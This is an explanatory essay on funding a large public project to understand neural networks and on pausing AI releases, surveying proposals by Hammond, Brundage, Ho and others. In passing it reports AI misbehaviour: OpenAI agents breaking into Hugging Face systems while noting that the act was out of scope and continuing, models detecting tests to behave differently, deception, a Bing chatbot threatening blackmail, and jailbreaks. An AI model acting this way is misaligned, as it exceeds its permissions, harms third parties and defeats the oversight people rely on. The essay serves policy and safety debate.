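# Understanding Deep Learning Before Releasing Advanced AI: The Case for a Large Public Research Project and for Pausing Releases

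## What it means to understand a neural network, and what a pause would stop

Deep learning is the method behind the best-known recent AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers set up a neural network, a program that calculates in many layers (hence "deep") and whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. They then train the network by running an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. The method works, but developers do not write the rules the program follows and cannot fully explain how it does what it does.

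Some researchers and writers therefore call on governments to fund a very large research effort into how neural networks work. Supporters often compare this effort to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They also call on developers to withhold new advanced systems from the public until the research produces results.

A person can support the research project without supporting the pause, or the pause without the project. Someone who thinks that models in use do more good than harm may want a government to fund the research while companies keep selling new models. Someone else may want releases to stop for reasons that research wouldn't settle, such as missing laws or weak defences against hacking, and may doubt that a state programme would discover much. Linking the two demands requires believing that research can supply the missing understanding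 in the time a pause could last. Much depends on what "understanding" and "pause" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### How training sets the weights

A network with three weights is small enough to work by hand. Suppose it has to compute a tax: 20 per cent of whatever part of a person's income exceeds an allowance. It receives the income *x* and the allowance *z*, in units of ten thousand, and computes

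h = max(0, a·x + b·z), and then y = c·h,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights and *y* is the estimated tax. Nobody gives the network the rule. It gets only examples, each with an income, an allowance and the correct tax.

Suppose the weights start at a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.1, and the first example is an income of 30,000 with an allowance of 10,000. The correct tax is 4,000, or 0.4 in these units. The network computes h = 3 and y = 0.3, which is too low. The training procedure works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. With the usual measure of error, ½(y − 0.4)², the slopes are −0.03 for a, −0.01 for b and −0.3 for c. The procedure moves each weight against its slope by a tenth of the slope's size. The new weights are a = 1.003, b = 0.001 and c = 0.13, which raise the estimate to 0.39.

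A larger allowance should lower the tax, so the weight *b* should have gone down, but it went up because this one example could not show how the tax changes with the allowance. Examples with other allowances push it back down. After many small steps over varied examples, the weights settle near a = 0.73, b = −0.73 and c = 0.27.

Anyone can work out what these numbers do with a little effort. Because *a* and *b* are equal and opposite, the network subtracts the allowance from the income. The "max" turns a negative result into zero, so *h* is taxable income multiplied by a constant. The tax rate is 0.73 times 0.27, or about 0.2. The weights 1, −1 and 0.2 compute the same tax, so no single weight has a meaning apart from the others. If the rate rose to 25 per cent, someone could change *c* by hand to match.

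A network with a trillion weights is trained in much the same way. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI published in September 2026, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed" and describes it as roughly the product of a computer repeating one simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. But the result is no longer easy to read. At one weight a second, a person would need almost 32,000 years to look at them all, and would then have a list of unlabelled numbers, each of which matters only in combination with many others. The developers chose the network's layout, its data and the measure of error, but not the weights themselves.

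Older AI systems were different in this respect. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have explained exactly what every number in it meant, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. That page accompanies a book whose authors campaign against building superhuman AI, but the contrast with Deep Blue doesn't depend on their argument against building it.

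Developers have access to the numbers inside their networks, and the hard part is making sense of them. In Mounk and Bau's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, an interview, the computer scientist David Bau points out that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a researcher with an artificial network can record billions of signals in minutes. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post, argues that the phrase "black box" combines two separate claims: that nobody can look inside, and that nobody has finished understanding what is there. The first is true for a customer who only exchanges text with a company's server, but not for anyone who has the weights. Henry compares the situation to that of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue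 about what the wiring does.

### Prediction, explanation and theory

"Understanding" a network can mean at least three things, and a developer could have any one of them without the others.

Prediction means knowing what a model will do, including in situations that nobody has tried. This is trivial for the tax network. For a large model, developers mostly rely on testing, which cannot rule out rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less often than about 3 times in 10,000. (The bound is the failure rate *p* at which the model would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05.) At a million uses a day, that could still mean about 300 failures daily. The bound also holds only if real use resembles the tests. Henry agrees with a physicist, Barak Shoshany, that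 if a model can detect a test and then behave differently, this undermines testing, however many tests the model passes.

With good predictions, a developer could promise before release that the rate of a specified harm would not exceed a certain limit under stated conditions, even if it could not explain why. Actuaries make such promises about drivers they have never met, but they have long records of similar drivers, and a new model may have no close precedent.

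Explanation means tracing a particular behaviour to what happens inside the model, which researchers call interpretability. Bau reduces this work to two questions: what information does the network hold at a given point, and which of that information does it use? These questions differ because a model may hold a fact that plays no part in its answer. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a demonstration by researchers at the laboratory Transluce, who studied a model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9. They found that it was drawing on associations with dates and Bible verses, and the error went away when they suppressed those associations.

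A developer with explanations of this quality could promise that it had fixed the cause of a fault, whereas retraining might only have hidden the fault. It could also promise that a model behaves well for the right reason. Two models may both refuse every request for help with a weapon during testing, one because it refuses such requests generally and the other because it has detected a test. Their test records would be identical, so the developer could tell them apart only by examining their internals. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, goes further and describes how developers might switch off the parts of a model that produce deceit and continuously monitor its internals while customers use it. That would require explaining nearly everything a model does, and an explanation of one answer may reveal little about the next.

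Theory means knowing why training produces the models it does. In the tax example, one can prove in advance that any successful training run must end with the tax rule, because with sufficiently varied examples the error reaches zero only where *a* and *b* are equal and opposite and *a* times *c* equals 0.2. A comparable theory of deep learning would let a developer make guarantees about a model before training it, for instance that a given recipe will not produce a system that deceives its users. Prediction by testing and explanation by inspection both require a model that already exists.

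No such theory is available. Developers can use regularities called scaling laws to forecast fairly well how a model's average error falls as they add data and computing power, but they cannot reliably infer its abilities from that error. Pachocki acknowledges this in a November 2026 post on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Developers often discover what a new model can do only after they have built it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A technology can still be useful without such a theory. Hyperdimensional gives the example of the steam engine, which people built and ran long before anyone could explain it with thermodynamics.

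### What developers say they do not understand

Leading AI developers acknowledge that they do not fully understand their models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and that outsiders are right to be concerned. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." Pachocki wrote in his September 2026 essay that researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand".

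Several recent statements suggest the task is getting harder. In a later *Behind the Curtain* column, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, or how well a model's behavior matches what its makers intend. "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", he wrote, and it will need new techniques, perhaps from interpretability.

One existing technique that can be revealing is to read the chain of thought, the text that many models write for themselves while working on a problem. For example, after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, investigators found a note in which one agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, that its peers were doing it, and that it should continue. But Bau warns that the text is one more output of the network and does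 not faithfully reflect everything that happens inside. Fortune (2025) reported a warning from 40 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, that developers could lose even this limited ability to monitor models as they advance. A little over a year later, Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

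Anthropic made a similar admission, in legal language, in its October 2026 share filing. The company said that AI which contributes to its own development could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). This is weaker evidence than what researchers volunteer, because companies selling shares have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. An expert on share offerings told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

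In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. According to If Anyone Builds It, a partner at the firm later conceded that it was. People still disagree about how quickly the gap in understanding might close, and Axios reports that AI companies argue you don't need to fully understand a technology to tame or trust it.

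### From pretraining to open weights

A pause can come at different stages of a model's development or release. In the table, "release pause" means a halt to general releases, and "training pause" means a halt to training more capable models.

| Stage | What happens | Under a release pause | Under a training pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection; this is the most expensive stage | Continues | Stops for more capable models |
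| Later training | Rewards for good answers and completed tasks shape abilities and conduct | Continues | Stops where it would add capability |
| Internal use | The developer's staff test the model and work with it, including on its successors | Continues | Continues with existing models |
| Restricted access | Selected testers or customers use the model | Continues, unless the rule covers it | Continues with existing models |
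| General release | The public or any paying customer can use the model | Stops for new models | Continues for finished models |
| Open weights | Anyone can download the weights, and nobody can recall them | Stops for new models | Continues for finished models |

The order is not strict. Developers often train a model further after its release, and some models never leave the building.

A release pause would still let the developer use a model that the public cannot. The Hugging Face break-in began while OpenAI's agents were working on a coding benchmark, with no customer involved, so a ban on general release would not by itself have prevented it. A training pause would let a company keep selling a powerful model it had already finished, or publish the weights. It is also unclear exactly what each pause would cover. A company under a release pause might admit customers one at a time until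 "restricted access" covered half the market. For a training pause, someone has to decide when later training adds enough capability to count. A limit on pretraining alone would miss much of that added capability because, as Pachocki notes, reasoning in a chain of thought makes models more capable without improving their perplexity score.

His own proposal, as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, is that developers commit to not crossing common thresholds until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The condition resembles the one that supporters of a release pause have in mind, but a model below the threshold could go on sale immediately. PYMNTS adds that he named neither a first threshold nor a date. Amodei's proposed legislation goes further. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to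 January*, reports that regulators could block internal training and internal deployment, as well as commercial release, if they judged the risk unacceptable. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down.

Press coverage of that essay shows how easily the two pauses get confused. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) by at least six weeks, and that its current models stayed available. Mathur reported the same delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the news as a pause on release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced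 AI models to improve safety* reported both a pause on general releases and the delay to pretraining. It also reported that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. This wait is meant to guard against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. It differs from both kinds of pause because it restricts internal use, which neither of them would.

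## The case for a large public research project

Neither kind of pause would by itself produce any knowledge of how neural networks work. People would still have to do the research. Supporters of a large public project think that companies will do too little of it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers make models more capable faster than anyone learns how the models work.
2. A company gains little from knowledge that its rivals can use too, or that leads to no product.
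3. Researchers outside the companies lack the models and the computing power to do the work themselves.
4. So governments have to pay for it.

The economist Samuel Hammond made an early version of this case in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation blog post that expands on an essay he had written for Politico a week before.

### Is understanding falling behind?

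Hammond's main example was an OpenAI experiment that used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. (A neuron is a single unit of the network, like *h* in the tax example.) Only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for 80 per cent or more of what the neuron did, and the researchers found most of those neurons uninteresting. Interesting neurons tended to do several jobs at once. The method also needs a strong model to explain a weak one, and Hammond points out that nobody will delay releasing GPT-6 until GPT-8 exists to explain it.

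The experiment is good evidence of how little anyone understood in 2023, but weaker evidence that understanding was falling behind capabilities. Nobody has a way to compare how fast the two advance, and single neurons may be the wrong thing to explain. Developers' accounts of their own work are better evidence. Hubinger, for example, has said that auditing models for alignment is getting really hard. But the case for a project doesn't depend on whether understanding is falling behind, because it is enough that companies sell models whose failures they can't reliably predict or explain.

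### What companies will not pay for

A public good is something people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others. In a one-sentence footnote in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe AI safety as a public good that may lack funding for this reason. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so this is partly a view from inside the industry.

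Suppose a method for detecting deceptive models would cost $300 million to develop. Each of five developers would gain $100 million from it, and everyone else together would gain $1 billion from avoided accidents. The method would be worth $1.5 billion in all, five times its cost. Yet a company that paid for it alone would lose $200 million, so it would do better to wait for a rival to fund the work and publish the method.

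The five companies could fund the method without government money by splitting the bill at $60 million each, which would leave each of them $40 million ahead. But if the method cost $600 million, they would refuse even to share the bill, because their combined gain would be only $500 million. The method would still be worth two and a half times its price. So the case for public money is strongest where the benefits go mainly to people who neither make nor buy AI.

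Companies that pool their research may also run into competition law. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, notes that antitrust law has no exception for safety and suspects that governments would have to give special permission. (Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and his post sets out a plan for a shared project, described below.)

Some research doesn't appeal to companies even if they can keep the results to themselves. Hammond gives the example of models designed to be easier to interpret but that perform somewhat worse. He wrote that companies weren't racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training more than toy versions of them.

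The claim that companies gain little is too strong, because customers will pay for reliability. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a think tank's blueprint for a European project, cites a Deloitte finding that organisations which regard AI's results as reliable are 24 per cent more likely to adopt it. Hammond himself counts the major AI companies among the leading organisations in alignment research, and his post gives no figures for what they were spending. Companies have good reason to study the faults that customers notice, but much less reason to study a rare failure that would mostly hurt people other than their customers.

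The same problem arises between countries. When one government pays for research and publishes it, every other government benefits without paying. Ho and colleagues therefore want countries to contribute to a joint project. It would publish its safety findings for everyone, but members could jointly own any commercially valuable by-products or license them cheaply, which gives countries some reason to join.

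### Outsiders, access and the need for public money

Researchers outside the companies mostly study models whose weights are public, which Brundage describes as a bit behind the state of the art. They also have far fewer chips. The EU's AI Factories programme, which gives startups and academics computing power, caps investment in each site at €400 million. That buys about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to the Centre for Future Generations, at a time when companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000.

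A government can buy chips, but it can't buy a company's best model unless the company agrees to sell. Ho and colleagues explain that a company might refuse because visiting researchers could copy the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, or learn enough about its design to build another. Ho and colleagues also suggest that outsiders can develop many safety tests with only a customer's access, by sending the model questions over the internet. Interpretability research requires the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive models.

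A government could ensure that the research happens by ordering the companies to pay for it. Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, a survey of threats from algorithms and AI and of possible remedies, quotes a call by Yoshua Bengio and others for companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A law requiring this of companies would raise a great deal of money without a public project, but the companies would then choose the research, and they could label a lot of ordinary product work "safety".

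Researchers may be harder to find than money. Byrd guessed that the world had about 500 AI safety researchers and between 50,000 and 100,000 other AI researchers. Devoting a third of the effort to safety would require one safety researcher for every two others, or at least 25,000 people, which is fifty times his estimate. People who already know the field would have to train them. *Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that argues for expanding AI safety on the model of the Manhattan Project, cites a complaint that research fellowships reject over 95 per cent of qualified applicants because they have too few mentors.

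Public bodies also hire slowly. The Centre for Future Generations treats EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, as a cautionary example. EuroHPC started work just ten months after it was proposed, but it added only 21 staff in 2023, bringing its total to 36.

The argument supports public funding more strongly than it supports a single large project. Grants, shared computing and a legal right of access to models would each address part of the problem. A single project would also have more bargaining power with the companies and provide one secure place to keep models that nobody wants in circulation. Both advantages are central to Hammond's plan.

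### Hammond's Manhattan Project

Hammond gives the project five functions:

1. It would bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and head off an arms race.
2. It would draw on the companies' staff to speed up the building of government-owned data centres under the highest security. These would have an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model couldn't get onto the internet.
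3. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities.
4. It would let academics and other outside scientists study the insides of large models.
5. It would run a cloud platform on which the government could train models for its own use. This would keep sensitive data private and give the state a hedge against corporate power.

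He says the first item would require the companies to join a public-private venture under officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, not just accept an invitation to the White House. Their first job would be to decide which work the project covers. He suggests three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories.

Green work uses or extends existing models. It includes almost all commercial products, and companies could continue it as before. Orange work includes building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. A company doing this would have to disclose its plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private. Red work includes very large training runs, which could take place only in the government's secure data centres. Officials could use the amount of computing in a training run as a rough marker for the upper tiers,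 though they might have to lower the threshold whenever someone found a more efficient way to train. Developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so under the original wording nearly every new frontier model would now be orange or red.

Only some of the data centres would be top secret. The others would mainly serve as what Hammond calls a jobs programme for mechanistic interpretability, the most fine-grained kind of interpretability research. He expected automation to help, but thought most of this work still took a lot of human labour. Existing groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center would help set priorities, or might run the research themselves.

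Hammond chose the Manhattan Project as his model because its scientists tried to master atomic weapons. He contrasts this with calls to stop work on more powerful AI, which he does not support. He wants the American government to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical" for companies, including some that it has reason to think are dangerous. Researchers could then look for deception or power-seeking years before a company could afford to sell a model with the same abilities. They could also train models to behave badly on purpose, an experiment he considers too risky for a private firm. His plan would still restrict companies a good deal. A developer in the orange tier could sell its model but not publish the weights, and one in the red tier could not train in its own buildings.

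He compares the Manhattan Project's $24 billion, in 2023 dollars, with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, a ratio of 120 to 1. He asks for "several billion dollars", less than the wartime sum. Suppose the government spent $4 billion on one training run, 20 times the $200 million spent on the largest company run. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, companies that kept their budgets constant would reach the government's level in 2 × log₁₀(20), or about 2.6 years. If they instead tripled their budgets every year, they would get there in about 16 months.

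So several billion dollars might have bought a head start of one to three years, and the government would have had to keep paying to stay ahead. The companies have since raised their spending greatly. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations. That money pays for data centres with many uses, so it isn't comparable with the price of one training run, but a government with a few billion dollars could no longer count on being ahead. The other functions Hammond describes, such as access for outside scientists, don't depend on outspending the companies.

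### Safety laboratories and a CERN for AI

In the same month as Hammond, the sociologist and statistician Jacy Reese Anthis called in Salon for an international "San Francisco Project", more ambitious than the Manhattan Project, to solve the technical problem of building safe AI. He left its form open, suggesting that governments could put researchers and computers in a single air-gapped site, fund safety laboratories across many universities, or offer cash prizes, perhaps including a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment. With prizes, governments would pay only for success, but judges would need more than a clean test record to recognise it. Entrants would also need access to large models.

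Anthis found the idea of a pause compelling but politically infeasible, because AI was expected to be so profitable and software is hard to regulate. He therefore proposed improving safety rather than trying to slow capabilities. The project would have to work only on safety and alignment, since otherwise it could also help make AI more capable.

Ho and colleagues propose a similar "AI Safety Project" and give more attention to how it would work. It would be modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European countries run together near Geneva, and ITER, an international fusion experiment. The project would have its own engineers and a lot of computing power, and would get AI models through agreements with developers. A separate body, the "Frontier AI Collaborative", would build frontier models, though Ho and colleagues allow that one institution could do both.

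Ho and colleagues also warn that hiring safety researchers away from AI companies could leave the companies less safe, since these researchers may do their best work next to the people who build the models. Joint appointments might help. Ho and colleagues don't conclude that the project is the best way to get the research done, and they don't give a budget.

Byrd wants a "crash project" with thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, under international control. In the near term they would try to make models more reliable and explainable, possibly by replacing neural networks with a different design. Alignment would take longer. Byrd takes seriously an objection from Kaushik and Korda, who wrote that "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means. The builders of the atomic bomb, by contrast, knew what they were supposed to build. He proposes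 starting with a small team, including philosophers, to work out what needs doing, and then expanding quickly. This seems sensible, but it means nobody can yet say what most of those researchers would do. Like Anthis, Byrd expects little from a pause, because bad actors could ignore it.

The most detailed budget comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank formerly called the International Center for Future Generations. It published its first proposal for a European institution, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues), in September 2024, two months after the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would propose a research council to pool Europe's resources as CERN does (The Next Web, 2024). The proposal asked for €35 billion over three years. The think tank's later blueprint puts the total at €30–35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centres.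 The EU, member countries and companies would provide the money. The institution would need more afterwards, partly because AI chips last only about four years.

Understanding neural networks is one of several aims in the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint. It would reserve at least a quarter of the project's resources, or at least €7.5 billion of the proposed budget, for foundational research, which covers interpretability, designs with mathematical guarantees, and more reliable reasoning. The rest could go to large models, hardware, and applications such as managing power grids. The blueprint argues for the project partly on the ground that Europe's economy is falling behind. Combining these aims may help win over finance ministers, but it also exposes the research to pressure for quick results, which is why the blueprint guarantees foundational research a minimum share.

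Brundage also uses the name "CERN for AI", but for a much more sweeping plan. Companies and countries would gradually merge their most advanced work into one civilian project. They would first design secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety and agree on the conditions for going further, then build AI well beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute the benefits around the world. He points out that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each currently help only one developer, who may not be the one with the most capable model. He offers no budget, leaves the commercial terms open, and says he isn't totally sure the plan is right.

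| Proposal | Aim | Budget | Access to models | Secrecy | Trains frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, Foundation for American Innovation | Learn what powerful models do before companies can afford them | "Several billion" dollars | Government compels companies to take part; outside scientists can study large models | Top-secret sites for the riskiest work | Yes, beyond what companies build |
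| Anthis, Salon | Solve the technical problem of safe AI | No total; perhaps a $1 billion prize | Not specified | Air-gapped site in one version | No; confined to safety |
| Ho and colleagues | Make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse | Not specified | Agreements with developers | Safety findings public, model details restricted | No; a separate body might |
| Byrd | Make AI reliable and explainable, then align it | No sum; thousands of researchers or more | Not specified | Not specified | Suggests one isolated experiment |
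| Centre for Future Generations | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and a stronger European economy | €30–35 billion over three years | Builds its own | Open by default, closed teams for sensitive work | Builds large models; frontier later |
| Brundage | Develop AI beyond human level safely and share it | Not specified | Members pool their work; outside scientists get controlled access | Weights secret, most else open | Yes, after work on security and safety |

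### Whether the project should build frontier models

Everyone listed in the table wants more safety research, but they disagree about whether the people who do it should also build some of the world's most capable models.

The best reason to build stronger models is that some dangerous behaviour may not exist in weaker ones. For example, researchers can't learn how a model behaves when it recognises a test by studying one that can't recognise tests. If companies are going to build such a model anyway, it would be better for researchers with no commercial interest in it to study it first in a sealed building. Byrd suggests an experiment of this kind, in which researchers would give a frontier model the goal of preserving itself, isolate it, and try to destroy it.

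The project might create the danger it was set up to study. Hammond concedes that his plan risks jumping straight to a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, but he would rather find out under controlled conditions. He argues that if alignment is as hard as the worst pessimists believe, either we are "dead anyway" or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting everything down.

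That reply works only if the companies would soon have reached the same point without help. Suppose alignment is difficult but solvable, and researchers need another ten years. A government that builds a dangerous model three years early then takes away three of those years. The gain might outweigh that loss if the early model taught researchers things they couldn't learn any other way. But Hammond doesn't estimate the gain or the loss, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so in advance.

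An air gap would reduce part of the risk. It would have closed the route that OpenAI's agents took into Hugging Face, but it would not stop a thief or a disloyal employee from carrying the weights out. Brundage observes that the world has large, insecure AI data centres and small, secure ones. He would put security before pooling any work on capabilities, because otherwise someone would probably steal the results. Hammond also wants security, but this conflicts with his wish to move fast.

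Knowledge of a laboratory's methods can leak even if its model weights do not. Under Hammond's plan, the companies would do their own red-tier work in government buildings, so their engineers would return to their employers knowing which methods had succeeded. Brundage would divide up the technical secrets so that no one person could take them all, but he admits that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. The Centre for Future Generations would publish the weights of its first models, then move to licensing, and then to access only through its own servers, as the models became more dangerous. Early publication would do little harm if those models were well behind the best, but a mistaken release could not be undone.

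A government might also change the project's purpose. In 2023, Hammond suggested the Department of Energy as a possible home for the project. Two years later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" and would win the global AI race (Fortune, 2025). A project to win that race would need much the same data centres as one that builds dangerous models in order to understand them, though its purpose would be very different. The article also describes a paper in which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and co-authors warn against treating AI as an all-or-nothing contest and prefer research spread across governments, companies and universities.

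Brundage accepts that his project would probably accelerate AI once it turned to capabilities, because members would move computing power over from safety research, combine their chips, and share tricks that each had kept from the others. He still thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than what is happening now. Several companies at about the same level can't easily slow down, because any that does may fall behind. A single project with a long lead could stop for months when something looked wrong, and a small rival couldn't catch up even by skipping every precaution.

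The argument is strong if the project really has a long lead. To get that lead, the project would need most of the leading companies, the United States, the countries that supply chipmaking equipment and, before too long, either China or a way to manage without its participation. Brundage suggests building up gradually, with one company contributing 1 per cent of its computing power, another matching it, the first raising its share to 3 per cent, and so on. If the process stalled halfway, though, the members would have pooled their secrets and sped up their work while serious competitors remained. If the merger succeeded, whoever controlled the project might hold enormous power. Brundage would address this by spreading the decisions widely, with public input on the rules for the AI's behaviour and perhaps some choices made by people picked at random.

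A project could avoid much of this danger by studying only models that companies have already trained. Ho and colleagues come close to that position, and Hammond's fourth function, which gives outside scientists access to large models, would fit it well. Studying these models adds little danger, because they exist whether or not anyone studies them. But someone who learns how a network reasons may also learn how to make it reason better, and the by-products that Ho and colleagues expect to license would presumably include some such improvements. Anthis's rule that the project should stick to safety would therefore be hard to enforce strictly.

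Researchers who could study only existing models would sometimes be working on problems that are out of date. How much that matters depends on whether their findings hold for the next generation of models, which nobody can know without testing them. But starting with existing models commits a government to very little. It can demand access now and check which findings carry over as companies release new models. Once it has somewhere secure to keep larger models, it can build them itself, but only for questions that no existing model can answer.

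## The case for holding back public releases until the systems are understood

Even a well-funded research project would take years to produce results, and companies would keep releasing new models in the meantime. People who want those releases to wait usually have some version of this argument in mind:

1. A general release exposes a great many people to a model at once.
2. Nobody can predict how the model will fail without understanding how it works.
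3. Some of the harm it could do is permanent.
4. Testing samples the model's behaviour but puts no limit on what it might do outside the tests.
5. So developers should not release the model until they understand it well enough.

### How the argument differs for closed models and open weights

A release can quickly expose people to a fault. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and about a week later the chatbot was in the news for suggesting that it would harm and blackmail users. In *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, an essay from the same month, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, point out that similar incidents had happened months before the formal launch. The episode is therefore better evidence that Microsoft rushed the release than that it didn't understand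 the system, since it had probably seen the fault already and could have delayed the launch without knowing the cause.

Google Flu Trends shows what can go wrong when nobody knows why a system works. It estimated flu cases from what people searched for on Google, but its estimates became highly inaccurate over time. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, repeated a columnist's warning about it that someone who doesn't know what lies behind a correlation won't know what might break it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, quoted the passage in *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), its complaint to the commission about GPT-4. Large neural networks also learn from correlations, and *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) cites a review that found no established theory of how they generalise to new cases.

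A model's abilities can surprise people too. According to *AI models are unpredictable digital brains*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, it took researchers 18 months after GPT-4's training ended to discover that it could hack websites on its own. By then it had been on sale for most of a year.

Developers can predict some failures without understanding their systems, because testing reveals many common faults. They have much more trouble with rare or unforeseen ones. If a model fails seriously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests will probably miss the failure, but if customers use the model a million times each day, they will encounter it about ten times a day.

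Some faults are hard to find however many tests a developer runs. There are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, or tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and Amodei notes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers can discover them only by trying. Deception is even harder to detect. He compares looking for it in a model's outward behaviour to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it.

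Suppose the developer of the model that fails ten times a day keeps it on its own servers and takes three days to notice. By then the failure has happened about 30 times, and the developer can switch the model off. It can correct 30 wrong tax estimates with little lasting harm, but it can't take back working instructions for a biological weapon. For closed models, the case for waiting rests mainly on the claim that testing can't rule out a first, very serious failure. A developer that could rule one out would have much less reason to wait, because it could fix lesser problems as they came up.

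Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can't switch the model off, and, as Amodei notes, users can strip away the guardrails. The developer would have to know before release what anyone could later make the model do, including by training it further. The permanence of an open-we	release matters most, because even fairly good tests would leave a small chance of having missed something serious, and that risk would remain for as long as people kept copies.

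The argument also depends on assuming that the losses from waiting are smaller than the harm it prevents, and that researchers will come to understand the systems if releases are delayed. Supporters of continued release deny the first assumption.

### Who has asked for what

People who have called for a pause have wanted to stop different things:

| Call | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
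| Marcus and Rempel Garner, February 2023 | Large-scale deployment of new AI | Governments have an effective safety framework |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months have passed |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy, March 2023 | Further commercial releases of GPT models | Safeguards and independent assessment are in place |
| PauseAI, since 2024 | Training of the most powerful general models, and release of models with dangerous capabilities | Developers can guarantee safety and an international agency approves |

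Marcus and Rempel Garner presented their proposal as a middle course. They thought that leaving the companies alone was foolhardy, but that a ban on AI research, which the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had proposed, would give up possible advances in science and medicine. Under their plan, research would continue under ethical and safety rules, while companies would stop releasing new chatbots to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI still released GPT-4 the following month.

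The best-known call for a pause, the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in late March, was about training. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules during the six-month pause. The signatories also asked for public funding of technical safety research, but they did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4 or anyone else to hold back a finished model. Marcus signed, although he would have preferred a pause on deployment.

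More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, a wiki page that lists it as "ignored by labs". A wiki is weak evidence of how the labs reacted, but companies have trained much more powerful models since.

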